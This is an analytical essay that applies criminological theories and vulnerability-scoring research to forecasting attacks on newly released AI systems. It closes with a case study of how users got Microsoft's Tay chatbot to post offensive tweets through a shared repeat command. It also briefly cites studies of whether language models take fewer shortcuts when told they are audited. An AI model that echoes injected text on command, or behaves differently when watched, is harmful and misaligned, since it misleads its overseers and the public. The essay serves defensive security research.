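# Predicting who will attack a newly released AI system, and why

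## The criminological models and how attacks are counted

When a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the public, most people use it for ordinary purposes, but a minority attack it. An attack is a deliberate use of the system against its maker's rules, or an attempt to disrupt it, steal access to it or harm people through it. Some attackers write jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce output its maker has prohibited. Some flood a service with traffic until it stops responding, and some take over accounts and run up bills on them. Others use the system to harm third parties, for instance by generating sexual images of a real person without their consent.

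Before launch, a developer would like to know who will attack its system and how hard they will try. Criminologists have asked similar questions about houses, cars and shops for decades. One branch of criminology, environmental criminology, studies the circumstances of a crime more than the character of the criminal. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, urged computer security researchers to borrow from that branch, partly because circumstances can explain offenses by people who fit no criminal profile.

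Recent papers that apply criminology to AI tend to treat the AI as a tool or possible offender rather than a victim. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, treats it as a swindler's tool and asks whether it might one day count as an offender itself. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) go further and study language models as possible rule-breakers, for example by testing whether a model takes fewer shortcuts after reading that a human auditor will review its work. When people attack an AI system, the offenders are human and the system is the target, like the parked car or empty house in older research.

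### Routine activity theory

The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why American crime rose through much of the prosperous 1960s, then rose more slowly in the 1970s, despite recessions and rising unemployment. This pattern is hard to explain if hardship causes crime. Cohen and Felson pointed to changes in daily life after the Second World War. More adults went out to work or study, which left more homes empty, and shops sold more goods, such as small televisions, that were worth stealing and light enough to carry. They argued that these changes could raise crime even if the number of would-be burglars stayed the same.

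A crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. A motivated offender is someone willing and able to commit the crime. The guardian of a house may be a neighbor at the window. For an AI system, guardianship includes the rules of use, the software that blocks or flags requests, and the staff who review suspicious accounts.

Cohen and Felson deliberately "take criminal inclination as given." The criminologist Majid Yar discusses that choice in a 2005 article, *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017). Yar explains that routine activity theorists accept that poverty or resentment can push people toward crime, but assume that motives are always plentiful, so changes in motive rarely drive changes in crime. This simplification is reasonable for burglary, but the developer of a new AI system wants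 to know who will attack as well as when, and the simplification leaves out the question of who.

Research on the motives of computer criminals fills some of the gap. Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising Cybercriminals*, reviewed studies of people who commit offenses such as hacking and writing malicious software. The motives they list include money, revenge, curiosity, a wish for power and recognition, absorption in the challenge of beating a security system, and a belief that punishment is unlikely. The offenders in these studies were mostly young, male and well educated. The evidence is thin, as Edwards and colleagues acknowledge, because many of the studies asked students about minor misdeeds. For one of the larger surveys, Hyslip and Holt in 2018 contacted 59,009 account holders at services that rent out floods of traffic for knocking websites offline, and received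 at least partial answers from 821 of them (1.4 percent). When asked to rate their own skill from 1 to 10, respondents most often chose 10, and next most often 1.

The theory is more useful for analyzing targets. Cohen and Felson divided a target's suitability into four parts. Value is what the target is worth to the offender rather than to its owner. Inertia is whatever makes the target hard to carry off or overcome, such as the weight of a refrigerator or the strength of a victim who fights back. Visibility is whether offenders know the target exists, and access is whether they can get to it. Other criminologists later turned properties like these into checklists for identifying products that are likely to be stolen.

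Inertia needs the most adaptation of the four properties because software has no weight. Its nearest equivalent is the effort an attacker needs to compromise the target. The table applies all four properties to a chatbot, which answers typed messages; an AI agent, which also acts for its owner, for example by reading email or running programs; and a model server, the machine that runs a model and answers requests from other software.

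| Property | Chatbot | AI agent | Model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Forbidden output; an embarrassing answer to show other people | The owner's files, passwords and money | Computing time to use or resell; the model itself; stored conversations |
| Inertia | How much persistence it takes to get past a refusal | Limits on what the agent may do without asking its owner | Caps on use; the sheer size of the model's files |
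| Visibility | Fame; whether its answers appear in public | Fame of the product; whether strangers can find individual copies online | Whether a scan of the internet turns it up |
| Access | Price, sign-up rules, countries served | Every channel by which a stranger's words can reach it | Whether it demands a password or key |

Inertia works differently for chatbots than for physical goods. A refrigerator's weight makes it harder to steal without making burglars want it more. But if Edwards and colleagues are right that some offenders enjoy the challenge itself, a chatbot that its maker advertises as hard to break becomes more valuable to those people as its resistance grows. The same safeguard could therefore deter a thief and attract a hobbyist, which a forecast that treats attackers as one population will miss.

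### Offenders and targets that never meet

Cohen and Felson's three elements have to come together, which in 1979 meant being in the same place at the same time. Much of the theory's predictive power comes from this requirement. Burglars tend to work near places they know, and houses stand empty at regular hours, so an analyst who knows those places and hours can make useful predictions about where burglaries will happen.

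Yar doubted that this holds online. An online offender can instantly reach potential victims anywhere, approach thousands of them at once, and use an invented identity. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts can be adapted to online crime to a significant degree, but that online and offline settings differ too much for the whole framework to apply unchanged. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and Cybercrime*, divide the objection into one about space, that online locations are volatile and have no distance between them, and one about time, that online activity follows no dependable timetable.

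Miró-Llinares and Moneva answer that offender and target still meet online, in what they call a "cyber place," but need not be there at the same time. For example, a fraudster and a victim meet in the victim's inbox even if the fraudster sends the email on Monday and the victim opens it on Thursday. The internet may even multiply such meetings, because a single action can keep catching people for months. The idea fits AI agents well. An attacker can leave a malicious message for an agent to come across later, when the attacker is no longer active.

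This seems right as a defense of the theory's vocabulary, but it does less to defend the theory's usefulness in forecasting. If practically everyone online can reach every public chatbot, accessibility cannot explain why attackers target one chatbot and not another. The explanation has to come from the other parts of the theory, chiefly visibility, value and guardianship.

Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested those parts on a sample of 9,161 people and six kinds of online crime to see which characteristics were associated with becoming a victim. Visibility clearly mattered. The effects of accessibility and personal guardianship (the precautions people take themselves) varied by crime. Value and technical guardianship had almost no effect. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability*,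 report conflicting results from other researchers.

The visibility result is the most interesting one for AI systems because it comes closest in this literature to predicting that famous systems will have more trouble with attackers. It should carry only modest weight, since the victims in the sample were individuals, many of whom were presumably attacked by offenders who targeted many people at once and had little reason to care what any one of them owned. Someone who sets out to break a particular company's chatbot has chosen that target deliberately, so the target's value could easily matter more than it did in the survey.

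Sutton (2018) raises a different objection in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme*, arguing that the three elements cannot explain a failed attempt. If a burglar gives up at a locked door, then either a capable guardian was present after all or the target was unsuitable, and the theory implies that no crime should have taken place. We learn whether the guardian was capable only by seeing how the crime turned out, which makes the theory a truism. This is a serious problem for AI, because records of attacks on a chatbot consist largely of attempts, and many of them fail. We can avoid it by treating guardianship and suitability as matters of degree that an offender estimates in advance, perhaps wrongly, but this requires an account of how offenders decide.

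### Rational choice and deterrence

One criminological model is rational choice theory, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed for criminology in the 1980s. It holds that offenders weigh what they expect to gain against the effort and the risk, using whatever information they have. Situational crime prevention applies this idea by changing the setting so that offending takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less gain. Ife and colleagues match its techniques to computer systems, where passwords and firewalls act like locks, users who report abuse act like watchful residents, and terms of use act like posted signs. Critics object that such measures ignore the root causes of crime or merely push it elsewhere. Ife and colleagues respond to the second objection by pointing out that most studies of displacement found a net reduction in crime. It is doubtful that this finding applies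 to AI, because someone turned away by one chatbot can immediately open another.

Deterrence theory concentrates on the risk. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, separates three features of punishment that go back to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham: certainty, the probability that a crime leads to a legal sanction; severity, how unpleasant the sanction is; and immediacy, how soon it follows. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that certainty deters more than severity, and more precisely that the certainty of being caught is what deters. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research digest for policymakers from the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment."

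At first sight this is puzzling. Suppose that a person attacks when

benefit > effort + p × F

where p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Doubling p and doubling F then have exactly the same effect. Nagin's explanation is that getting caught has costs of its own, such as the disapproval of friends and family or the loss of a job, and these arrive whatever the sentence turns out to be. Call them S, so that the expected cost becomes p × (F + S). With invented values of p = 0.1, F = 1 and S = 4, the expected cost is 0.5. Doubling the penalty raises it to 0.6. Doubling the chance of capture raises it to 1.0.

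Nagin's evidence comes from ordinary crime. In Florida, offenders face much harsher courts from the day they turn 18, yet Lee and McCrary found only a tiny drop in offending at that birthday, statistically indistinguishable from none. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offense than among a comparable group who did not, though the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes from this trial that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows.

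Deterrence depends more on the perceived odds of punishment than on the actual odds. Tyler (2024) reports in *Perceptual Deterrence* that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in deterrence, and that deterrence is an expensive way to obtain minor gains in compliance. Even changing people's beliefs may not change their behavior. Hjalmarsson found that when young American men reached the age of adult criminal liability, their estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, with no convincing sign that their behavior changed.

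For someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, F is often only a closed account. S is harder to guess. It may be close to zero for a person who uses a false name, and it is negative for a person whose friends admire the jailbreak, because getting noticed is then part of the reward. In that case, better detection without a real penalty would deter nobody and might encourage a few people. Only field tests can show whether warnings, lawsuits and prosecutions change this calculation for people online.

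### Counting attempts

A forecast needs a quantity to forecast. "Many attacks" can mean that a system has many users or that its users are unusually hostile, and these call for different responses. A simple formula keeps them apart:

expected attempts = people reached × share who attack × attempts per attacker

The left-hand side is the attack volume, the total number of attempts in a period. People reached measures exposure, and in practice an analyst would count users. Dividing both sides by people reached removes exposure and gives the attack intensity, the number of attempts per user, which equals the share who attack multiplied by the attempts per attacker. For model servers and for agents that people run on their own machines, the number of reachable copies is a better denominator than the number of users, so intensity becomes attempts per reachable copy.

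The formula resembles a risk model in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the harm from AI misuse using four factors: the number of people or groups carrying out a type of attack, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the first two gives the number of attempts per year. Splitting the number of attackers into people reached and the share who attack adds only a way to tell whether there are more attackers because more people were reached or because a larger share of them attacked.

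The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users in its first month, 1 percent of them attack it, and each attacker tries five times. Then a burst of news coverage brings ten times as many people.

| Situation | People reached | Share who attack | Attempts per attacker | Volume | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coverage | 100,000 | 1% | 5 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
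| Newcomers resemble earlier users | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5 | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Newcomers are tamer | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 25,000 | 0.025 |
| Coverage attracts attackers | 1,000,000 | 2% | 5 | 100,000 | 0.10 |

In the second row, publicity multiplies the volume by ten but leaves the intensity unchanged. The security team has ten times the work, and a newspaper could accurately report a tenfold increase in attacks, but the average user is no more hostile than before. In the third row, the volume still rises fivefold even though the intensity halves. Publicity changes the kind of users the system attracts only in the last row.

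Criminologists make the same distinction between places. A crime generator is a place with a lot of crime because it has a lot of people, such as a car park during a concert. A crime attractor, such as a jewelry store, draws offenders because of what it holds. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests comparing counts with rates to tell them apart: both have many crimes, but the rate per target is low for generators and high for attractors. It adds a third type, the crime enabler, where controls on behavior have weakened. Enablers have few crimes but a high rate, because few targets go there. A little-known chatbot with lax rules could fit this pattern. The labels describe patterns better than they explain them. Tether (2021), in a doctoral thesis on generators and attractors, found that researchers understand little about how such places form, and that patterns from a computer simulation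 of them did not appear in the matching crime data.

The formula also hides how attempts are distributed among attackers. An average of five attempts could mean that all 1,000 attackers tried five times, or that 990 tried once and ten tried 401 times each. A company facing those ten needs a different defense. Attempts have no natural unit either. A jailbreaker may send thirty messages in pursuit of one forbidden answer, and a single decision to flood a service can generate millions of requests, so comparisons of intensity make sense only within one kind of attack. Guardianship distorts the count too, because a company that starts watching its users more closely will record more attempts even if nobody has changed their behavior.

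### Three hypotheses

The first candidate predictor of attacks is novelty, meaning how recently a system was released. A new system has faults that nobody has yet claimed credit for finding, and its guardians have had little practice. If novelty matters in its own right, a new system should draw more attempts per user than an older one that gets equal attention, and that number should fall as the system ages. It would count against this hypothesis if an old system that suddenly became famous drew as many attempts per user as a new one, or if new systems released quietly drew few attacks.

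Publicity, the public attention a system receives whether or not it is new, leads to a weak prediction and a strong one. The weak prediction is that attention raises attack volume. This almost follows from the fact that attention brings more users, and it would be false only if attempts stayed flat when attention surged, or if obscure systems were attacked as often as famous ones. The strong prediction is that attention raises intensity, because a larger share of users are attackers or because each attacker tries harder. If volume grew only in proportion to the number of users, that would be evidence against the strong prediction. Reports that give total attacks on an AI system but no user count therefore cannot be used to test it.

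The remaining hypothesis is that weak sanctions encourage attacks. If attackers weigh the consequences, intensity should be higher where they expect to go unnoticed or unpunished, and it should drop when the chance of detection and punishment visibly rises. Finding the same intensity on two similar systems with very different penalties would count against the hypothesis, as would attacks continuing unchanged after a well-publicized crackdown. A fall in attacks after a company tightens its filters is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because tighter filters also make attacks harder, and people may have stopped for that reason rather than from fear of punishment.

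These predictors are hard to separate at an ordinary product launch, because the system is at its newest, press attention is often at its peak, and the company may not yet have banned anyone. A surge of attacks in launch week therefore fits all three hypotheses about equally well. Cases where the predictors change at different times are more informative, such as a system that became famous long after its release, or one whose owner changed the penalties while its audience stayed much the same.

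## Earlier forecasts: cars, phones and software

Criminologists have spent decades trying to predict which new products will attract crime. In 1997 the British criminologist Ken Pease described what tends to happen without such predictions. A company designs a product without considering crime, criminals find and exploit its weaknesses, and the company then adds a fix, usually a partial one. Pease called the period of exploitation a crime harvest. *Definition of Final Crime Risk Assessment Mechanism* (Armitage, Clarke and colleagues, 2006), which Pease co-wrote, gives the example of the Penny Black, a postage stamp that Britain introduced in 1840. Post offices canceled the stamps with a red ink that could be washed off, so people cleaned and reused them. A year later the post office replaced the Penny Black with the Penny Red, which it canceled in a black ink that did not wash off.

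Mobile phones followed a similar course. *Hot Products* (Clarke, 1999) reports that 1.0 percent of thefts of personal property in the 1996 British Crime Survey involved phones, compared with 2.1 percent in the 1998 survey. In the United States the larger problem was cloning, in which criminals copied a phone's identifying numbers so that its owner paid for their calls. Cloning cost phone companies there more than $800 million in 1995. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, technical fixes had nearly ended cloning by December 1999, without a matching surge in subscription fraud, where a criminal opens an account under a false name. The Center suggests that organized criminals could mass-produce clones but not false subscriptions.

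Companies are often slow to fix such problems because somebody else bears the cost. When thieves made calls on stolen SIM cards, the phone networks had to pay, and they quickly built a system to disconnect them. They could also have blocked stolen handsets, since each handset has its own number. But a network profits from a stolen handset if the new user puts in another SIM card and the victim buys a replacement. Armitage and colleagues found that progress on blocking handsets was slow and faltering. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes the same reluctance among American car makers in the 1960s and 1970s, who largely blamed theft on careless owners.

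The crime harvest comes after a delay, so it is weak evidence that novelty attracts crime. Clarke and Marcus Felson argued in 1998 that thefts of a mass-produced item stay low just after its introduction, because few people own one. Thefts climb as the item spreads, then fall once the market is saturated and the price has dropped. Their argument is about the total number of thefts, so the risk to each early owner could still be high or low. The British phone figures don't settle the question of individual risk either. Phones' share of thefts doubled while phones were also becoming more common, so the risk to each phone may not have changed.

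### Hot products

Cars allow a better test, because official registers and insurance records show how many of each model are on the road. Clarke found that older cars were at greater risk of theft than newer ones. One likely reason is that thieves wanted them for spare parts, and the illegal market for parts is larger for models that have been in production for some time. Newer cars were also more likely to be parked somewhere safer than the street outside the owner's home. In British survey data, this was the usual arrangement for 35 percent of cars up to three years old and 24 percent of cars at least ten years old. Theft rates also fell after a model had a major redesign. These findings are evidence against the idea that novelty attracts car thieves, but the main explanation may not carry over to chatbots, which have no spare parts.

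Thieves also strongly preferred some models to others. For new cars in the United States in 1993–95, theft claims were twenty times higher for the worst-affected model than for the least affected. Clarke and Harris had earlier separated American car thefts by purpose: temporary use, such as joyriding; stripping for parts, such as radios and wheels; and keeping or selling the car. They ranked 121 models from 1983–85 by their risk of each kind of theft, with 1 being the most at risk.

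| Model | Temporary use | Stripping | Keeping or selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Riviera | 1 | 34 | 66 |
| Volkswagen Cabriolet | 26 | 1 | 77 |
| Mercedes 380SEL/500SEL | 100 | 8 | 1 |

Joyriders wanted acceleration, thieves who stripped cars for parts wanted the good radios in German cars, and professional thieves wanted a profit. A forecaster who knew only that the Mercedes was expensive could have predicted that professionals would target it, but would have badly misjudged its appeal to joyriders. An AI system may likewise be a prime target for one group and of no interest to another.

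Clarke used the term "hot products" for the items thieves are most likely to take, and summed up their properties in the acronym CRAVED: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. The checklist revises Cohen and Felson's four properties of a suitable target, which Clarke thought neglected why people steal and what they do with the goods afterwards. Burglars took televisions and video recorders but tended to leave microwave ovens that were just as valuable and available, apparently because a microwave is less fun to own. Thieves rarely stole a Rolls-Royce for their own use because one parked outside their homes would attract unwelcome attention.

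A "disposable" product is one that is easy to sell, and Clarke suspected that this property might have the most influence on how much of a product thieves take. Langworthy and LeBeau had found that car theft rose in the immediate area when police set up an undercover operation to buy stolen cars. For an AI system, the equivalent question is whether attackers can sell what they gain, such as access to somebody's paid account, or, if they want admiration, whether they can show the result to other people.

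As Clarke acknowledged, owners protect their most attractive goods, which complicates all such lists because theft records then reflect what thieves can get as well as what they want. For example, many American supermarkets kept cigarettes off the open shelves, which would make cigarettes look less attractive to shoplifters than they were. Clarke also built CRAVED from past thefts, and a checklist that explains those well may still be poor at predicting the next hot product.

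### Project MARC

The European Commission funded an attempt to turn this kind of checklist into a forecast. In Project MARC, which ran from 2004 to 2006, Armitage and colleagues set out to measure the theft risk of electronic products, ideally while they were still prototypes. They started from a draft by Clarke and Graeme Newman that gave each product up to 21 points for vulnerability to theft and up to 25 for security. For example, a product earned two vulnerability points if a thief could carry it in one hand, and one each for being fashionable, conferring status and being aggressively advertised on such themes.

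Eight members of the project's steering group tried the draft on an Apple iPod and a Fujifilm digital camera, each working alone. Their vulnerability scores ranged from 11 to 18 for the iPod and from 7 to 19 for the camera. A manufacturer could therefore have been told that its camera was fairly safe or close to the maximum risk, depending on who filled in the form. The discussion afterwards helped to explain the spread. Some raters had imagined themselves as the owner, others as the thief or the manufacturer. Some took "concealable" to mean that a thief could hide the stolen camera, and others that the owner kept it out of sight, which would make theft less likely.

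The researchers then abandoned the points and asked 22 people to rate 15 products as low, medium or high in vulnerability and in security, with up to three reasons for each rating. Most worked for insurers, police forces or consumer groups, and only two represented manufacturers. Counting low as one, medium as two and high as three, a product's total could range from 22 to 66. For vulnerability, 14 of the 15 products scored between 49 and 63, and the other, a Palm handheld computer, scored 41. The raters evidently thought that almost any small electronic device was easy to steal. They may have been right, but such similar ratings would not help a manufacturer decide whether its own device needed special protection. Raters often gave a high price as a reason for vulnerability, yet their ratings had no relationship to the products' actual prices.

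The security ratings varied more, but the raters could name few security features beyond passwords and locks. Armitage and colleagues concluded that a security checklist would do harm, because manufacturers would aim for the listed features and stop inventing better ones. They recommended that technical experts judge each product's security individually.

Some raters, particularly those in Lithuania and the Czech Republic, gave lower vulnerability ratings to the iPod and Apple's PowerBook laptop, explaining that the products were not popular there and would be hard to resell. This modestly supports the idea that demand, which publicity can create, makes a target attractive, though the evidence is a handful of people's opinions about theft rather than data on actual thefts.

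Nobody compared MARC's scores with real thefts, so its success rate is unknown. Police records did not identify the make and model of stolen products, and the researchers judged that collecting this data would require an enormous separate project. Armitage and colleagues describe a separate forecast that did fail. Digital television set-top boxes looked like ideal targets for burglars because they were small, light and likely to cost more than £100. Then the industry began giving them away and recovering the cost through subscriptions, and the risk changed almost immediately. An AI company can change its prices and usage limits just as suddenly.

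The researchers proposed a "secure product" logo and traffic-light labels that would show shoppers a device's vulnerability and security. Six years later, in *Let's be brave!*, Armitage (2012) found that little of the work on designing crime out of products had moved from research into policy or practice. Armitage blamed a lack of central leadership, duplicated effort and a reluctance to try ideas that seemed unrealistic. She proposed the traffic-light labels again.

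### The honeymoon effect

Records of software security flaws are better than records of stolen cameras, because people who find flaws often publish them, with dates. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) used such records to study the early life of programs. Their sample covered a decade of data on several versions of the most popular operating systems, server programs and user applications, both open-source and closed-source. They followed each version from its release until its fourth vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) was disclosed. They called the time from release to the first vulnerability the honeymoon.

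Clark and colleagues found that new software tends to have a quiet period at the start, even though it contains the most obvious mistakes and nobody has yet repaired them. Attackers are more likely to find flaws in older, more familiar code. Circumstances outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the quality of the code did. The team favored familiarity as the explanation, since people have to learn how a system works before they can break it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2011), the abstract for a Black Hat conference talk on the research, describes the programmer's habit of reusing code as "deadly for security." Familiarity makes reused code dangerous because attackers may have already studied it in an earlier product.

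The honeymoon effect is evidence against the idea that novelty attracts attacks, but it is based on vulnerability disclosures, which are a poor measure of attempted attacks. A disclosure shows that somebody found a vulnerability, often without meaning any harm. A thousand people could attack a program in its first week and fail without appearing in this data. New versions also tend to start with few users, which gives everyone less reason to examine them.

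Chatbots may also not get the same honeymoon. Finding a flaw in an operating system usually takes expert study, whereas anyone who can type can try to argue a chatbot out of a refusal. If the honeymoon exists because attackers need time to learn a system, it should be short for a system they can attack in ordinary language, and shorter still for a new model that behaves much like the previous one. It might be longer for an AI agent with unfamiliar software around the model.

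### Why most possible attacks never happen

Economics gives another reason to expect a delay. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year, even though their security is full of holes. It argues that someone who attacks people in bulk needs an attack that is profitable on average, and many attacks that would work on a particular victim are not. The common view that a system is only as strong as its weakest link implies far more harm than we see, because it assumes that an attacker who finds one hole will get in.

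Their example is a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this trick works on one account in 10,000 and yields $1,000 each time. Trying it on a million people would bring in $100,000, but if learning each dog's name took a dollar's worth of the attacker's time, it would cost $1 million. A thief who happens to know the name of one victim's dog might profit from the trick, but a criminal business that relied on it would lose money.

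Attackers also save effort by reusing the same methods of attack. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, analyzed the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million real computers. The great majority of attacks on any given version of a program targeted a single vulnerability. Attackers used an exploit (a working method of attacking a flaw) for two years before replacing it with a new one. How often new exploits appeared depended on how often the software was updated, not on how much time had passed or whether the vulnerability was known.

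*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes the delay to the large fixed cost of developing an exploit. Suppose, for example, that an attacker's old exploit works on 40 of every 100 computers. An exploit for a newly discovered flaw would work on 45, but the old one already works on 38 of those, so the attacker would gain only seven, which may not justify the work of writing it. Now suppose that most users install an update that closes the old flaw but not the new one, and the old exploit now works on only five computers. The new exploit would then gain the attacker at least 40, so the update has created a reason to write it.

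The same reasoning applies to a newly released system. If an attack needs a purpose-built exploit with a fixed cost K, and each reachable copy is worth v to the attacker on average, then the attack pays only when

number of reachable copies × v > K

A new system with few users fails this test no matter how weak its defenses are. It becomes worth attacking when it becomes popular, which may happen at launch, months later or never. On this account, novelty alone does not attract attackers. If K is high, attackers even prefer old targets that they already know how to exploit.

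The argument applies to people who attack in bulk for profit, not to hobbyists who attack for the challenge and do not mind the hours it takes. It also weakens when an attacker can reuse a method that worked on an earlier system, because K is then close to zero. Both studies used data from a time when writing an exploit took skilled human labor. If AI models greatly reduce that labor, the delay that Allodi and colleagues describe should shrink, and smaller targets should become worth attacking.

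### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

Computer attacks tend to hit the same targets again, so knowing where past attacks fell makes later ones easier to forecast. Armitage and colleagues cite a study by Moitra and Konda of 6,684 computer sites, in which 27 percent had suffered at least three attacks and the ten worst-hit sites averaged 369 each.

Security teams already use a forecast built on this kind of history. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes from FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer security incidents. For each vulnerability in the public CVE catalog, EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days, and the estimates are updated daily.

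A machine-learning model produces the estimate. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the software's vendor, the age of the vulnerability, keywords in its description, ratings of its severity, mentions of it online and any published exploit code. The model also learns from real attacks. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) says the evidence of these attacks comes from network sensors, intrusion detection systems and decoy servers set up to record who attacks them. In *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, Jacobs (2025) put the number of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation at around 12,000 a month.

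The accuracy figures need careful reading because different versions of the model have used different measures. The original 2021 model predicted exploitation over the 12 months after disclosure. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports its ROC AUC as 0.838. This means that, given one exploited and one unexploited vulnerability picked at random, the model would assign the exploited one a higher probability about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

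The latest version is the fifth, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced for release on June 15, 2026. On data from May 4, it scored 0.633, 23 percent higher than version 4's 0.514. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The score reflects how reliably the model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above harmless ones, not the percentage of its predictions that are correct. Empirical Security builds the model and ran the comparison itself. Even so, a score about 25 times that of random guessing shows that some attacks on computers are predictable, which nobody established for MARC's cameras and phones.

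A good ranking can still miss many of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* also describes a test on 28,377 vulnerabilities in which a cutoff of 0.088 caught 48.89 percent of the exploited ones, so a team that fixed only the vulnerabilities above the cutoff would have left slightly more than half of the exploited ones open.

Knowing how much damage a flaw could do is not enough to forecast whether attackers will exploit it. When researchers ranked 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities using EPSS and three other scoring systems, including the standard severity score, only five made the top 100 in all four rankings. Empirical Security points out that a team that fixed everything with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 would have to fix more than half of all published vulnerabilities, though attackers exploit only a small fraction of them. Developers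 of AI systems could make the same mistake by assuming that the most dangerous possible misuse will also be the most common.

EPSS cannot score a system with no history. It rates known vulnerabilities one at a time, and a newly released product may not have any on record. A phrase that talks a chatbot out of a refusal would not normally be recorded as a vulnerability. Most of the useful inputs, such as published exploit code and recorded attacks, appear only after people have started to take an interest. The problem arises even for ordinary software. *FORGE* (2026) cites research by Parla on the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which found that serious flaws often had low or missing EPSS scores when they were added, although attackers were already using them.

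EPSS also estimates only whether exploitation will occur, not how many attempts there will be or who will make them, so a single criminal and a crowd of thousands could produce the same score. For a developer about to release an AI system, the closest substitute for its own history is the record of what happened to earlier AI systems after their public release.

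## Microsoft's Tay, 2016: a tested chatbot attacked on its first day

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on March 23, 2016, mainly on Twitter but also on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft meant it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), Tay told jokes, played games, commented on selfies and had learned some of its banter from improvisational comedians. By the evening of its release, it was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch.

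Tay posted roughly 96,000 tweets. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) puts the total for the 16 hours at more than 95,000, and Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 on the account at the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted some of the worst. We cannot work out the volume or intensity of the attack from the number of tweets Tay wrote, because we don't know how many people wrote to it or how many of them were hostile.

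### The message boards

The best evidence about the attackers comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author searched tweets and message-board threads in the days after the shutdown. Other times come from *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. The blog appears to use Pacific time, so the table adds three hours to convert its times to Eastern. Know Your Meme gives no time zone for the first tweet, but Eastern time is consistent with Tay having been online for 16 hours.

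| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet |
| About 2 pm | The first thread about Tay appears on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan |
| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user stumbles on a command that makes Tay repeat whatever it is told |
| 7:55 pm | Somebody posts instructions for the command on /pol/ |
| About midnight | Microsoft shuts Tay down |

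The first thread drew 315 replies, many with screenshots of what people had got Tay to write. According to the blog, these people provoked Tay more or less at random for the first few hours and showed no knowledge of how it worked. The repeat command then made it easy to get the remarks they wanted. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who joined in after seeing other people's results. This user failed to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark, then succeeded by telling it to repeat the words.

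Users of 4chan took part and shared a method that worked. It is much less clear whether they planned the attack together or produced most of the offensive tweets. In its first statement, reproduced in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft mentioned only "the types of interactions some people are having with it." Two days after the launch, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but named no message board and did not explain how the attack worked.

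Journalists often went further. IEEE Spectrum states as fact that a 4chan post urged users to flood Tay with racist and misogynistic messages. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined 56 news stories and found that a third described an orchestrated attack. Forty percent blamed Twitter users and 17 percent blamed Microsoft. The paper argues that the press had largely adopted Microsoft's account. If so, the number of stories that mention coordination is weak evidence that it happened.

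The timeline fits one person finding a trick and others copying it after seeing that it worked. This matters for forecasting because an attack that spreads by copying doesn't need an organizer, as a planned campaign does, but only one lucky discovery and somewhere to show it off.

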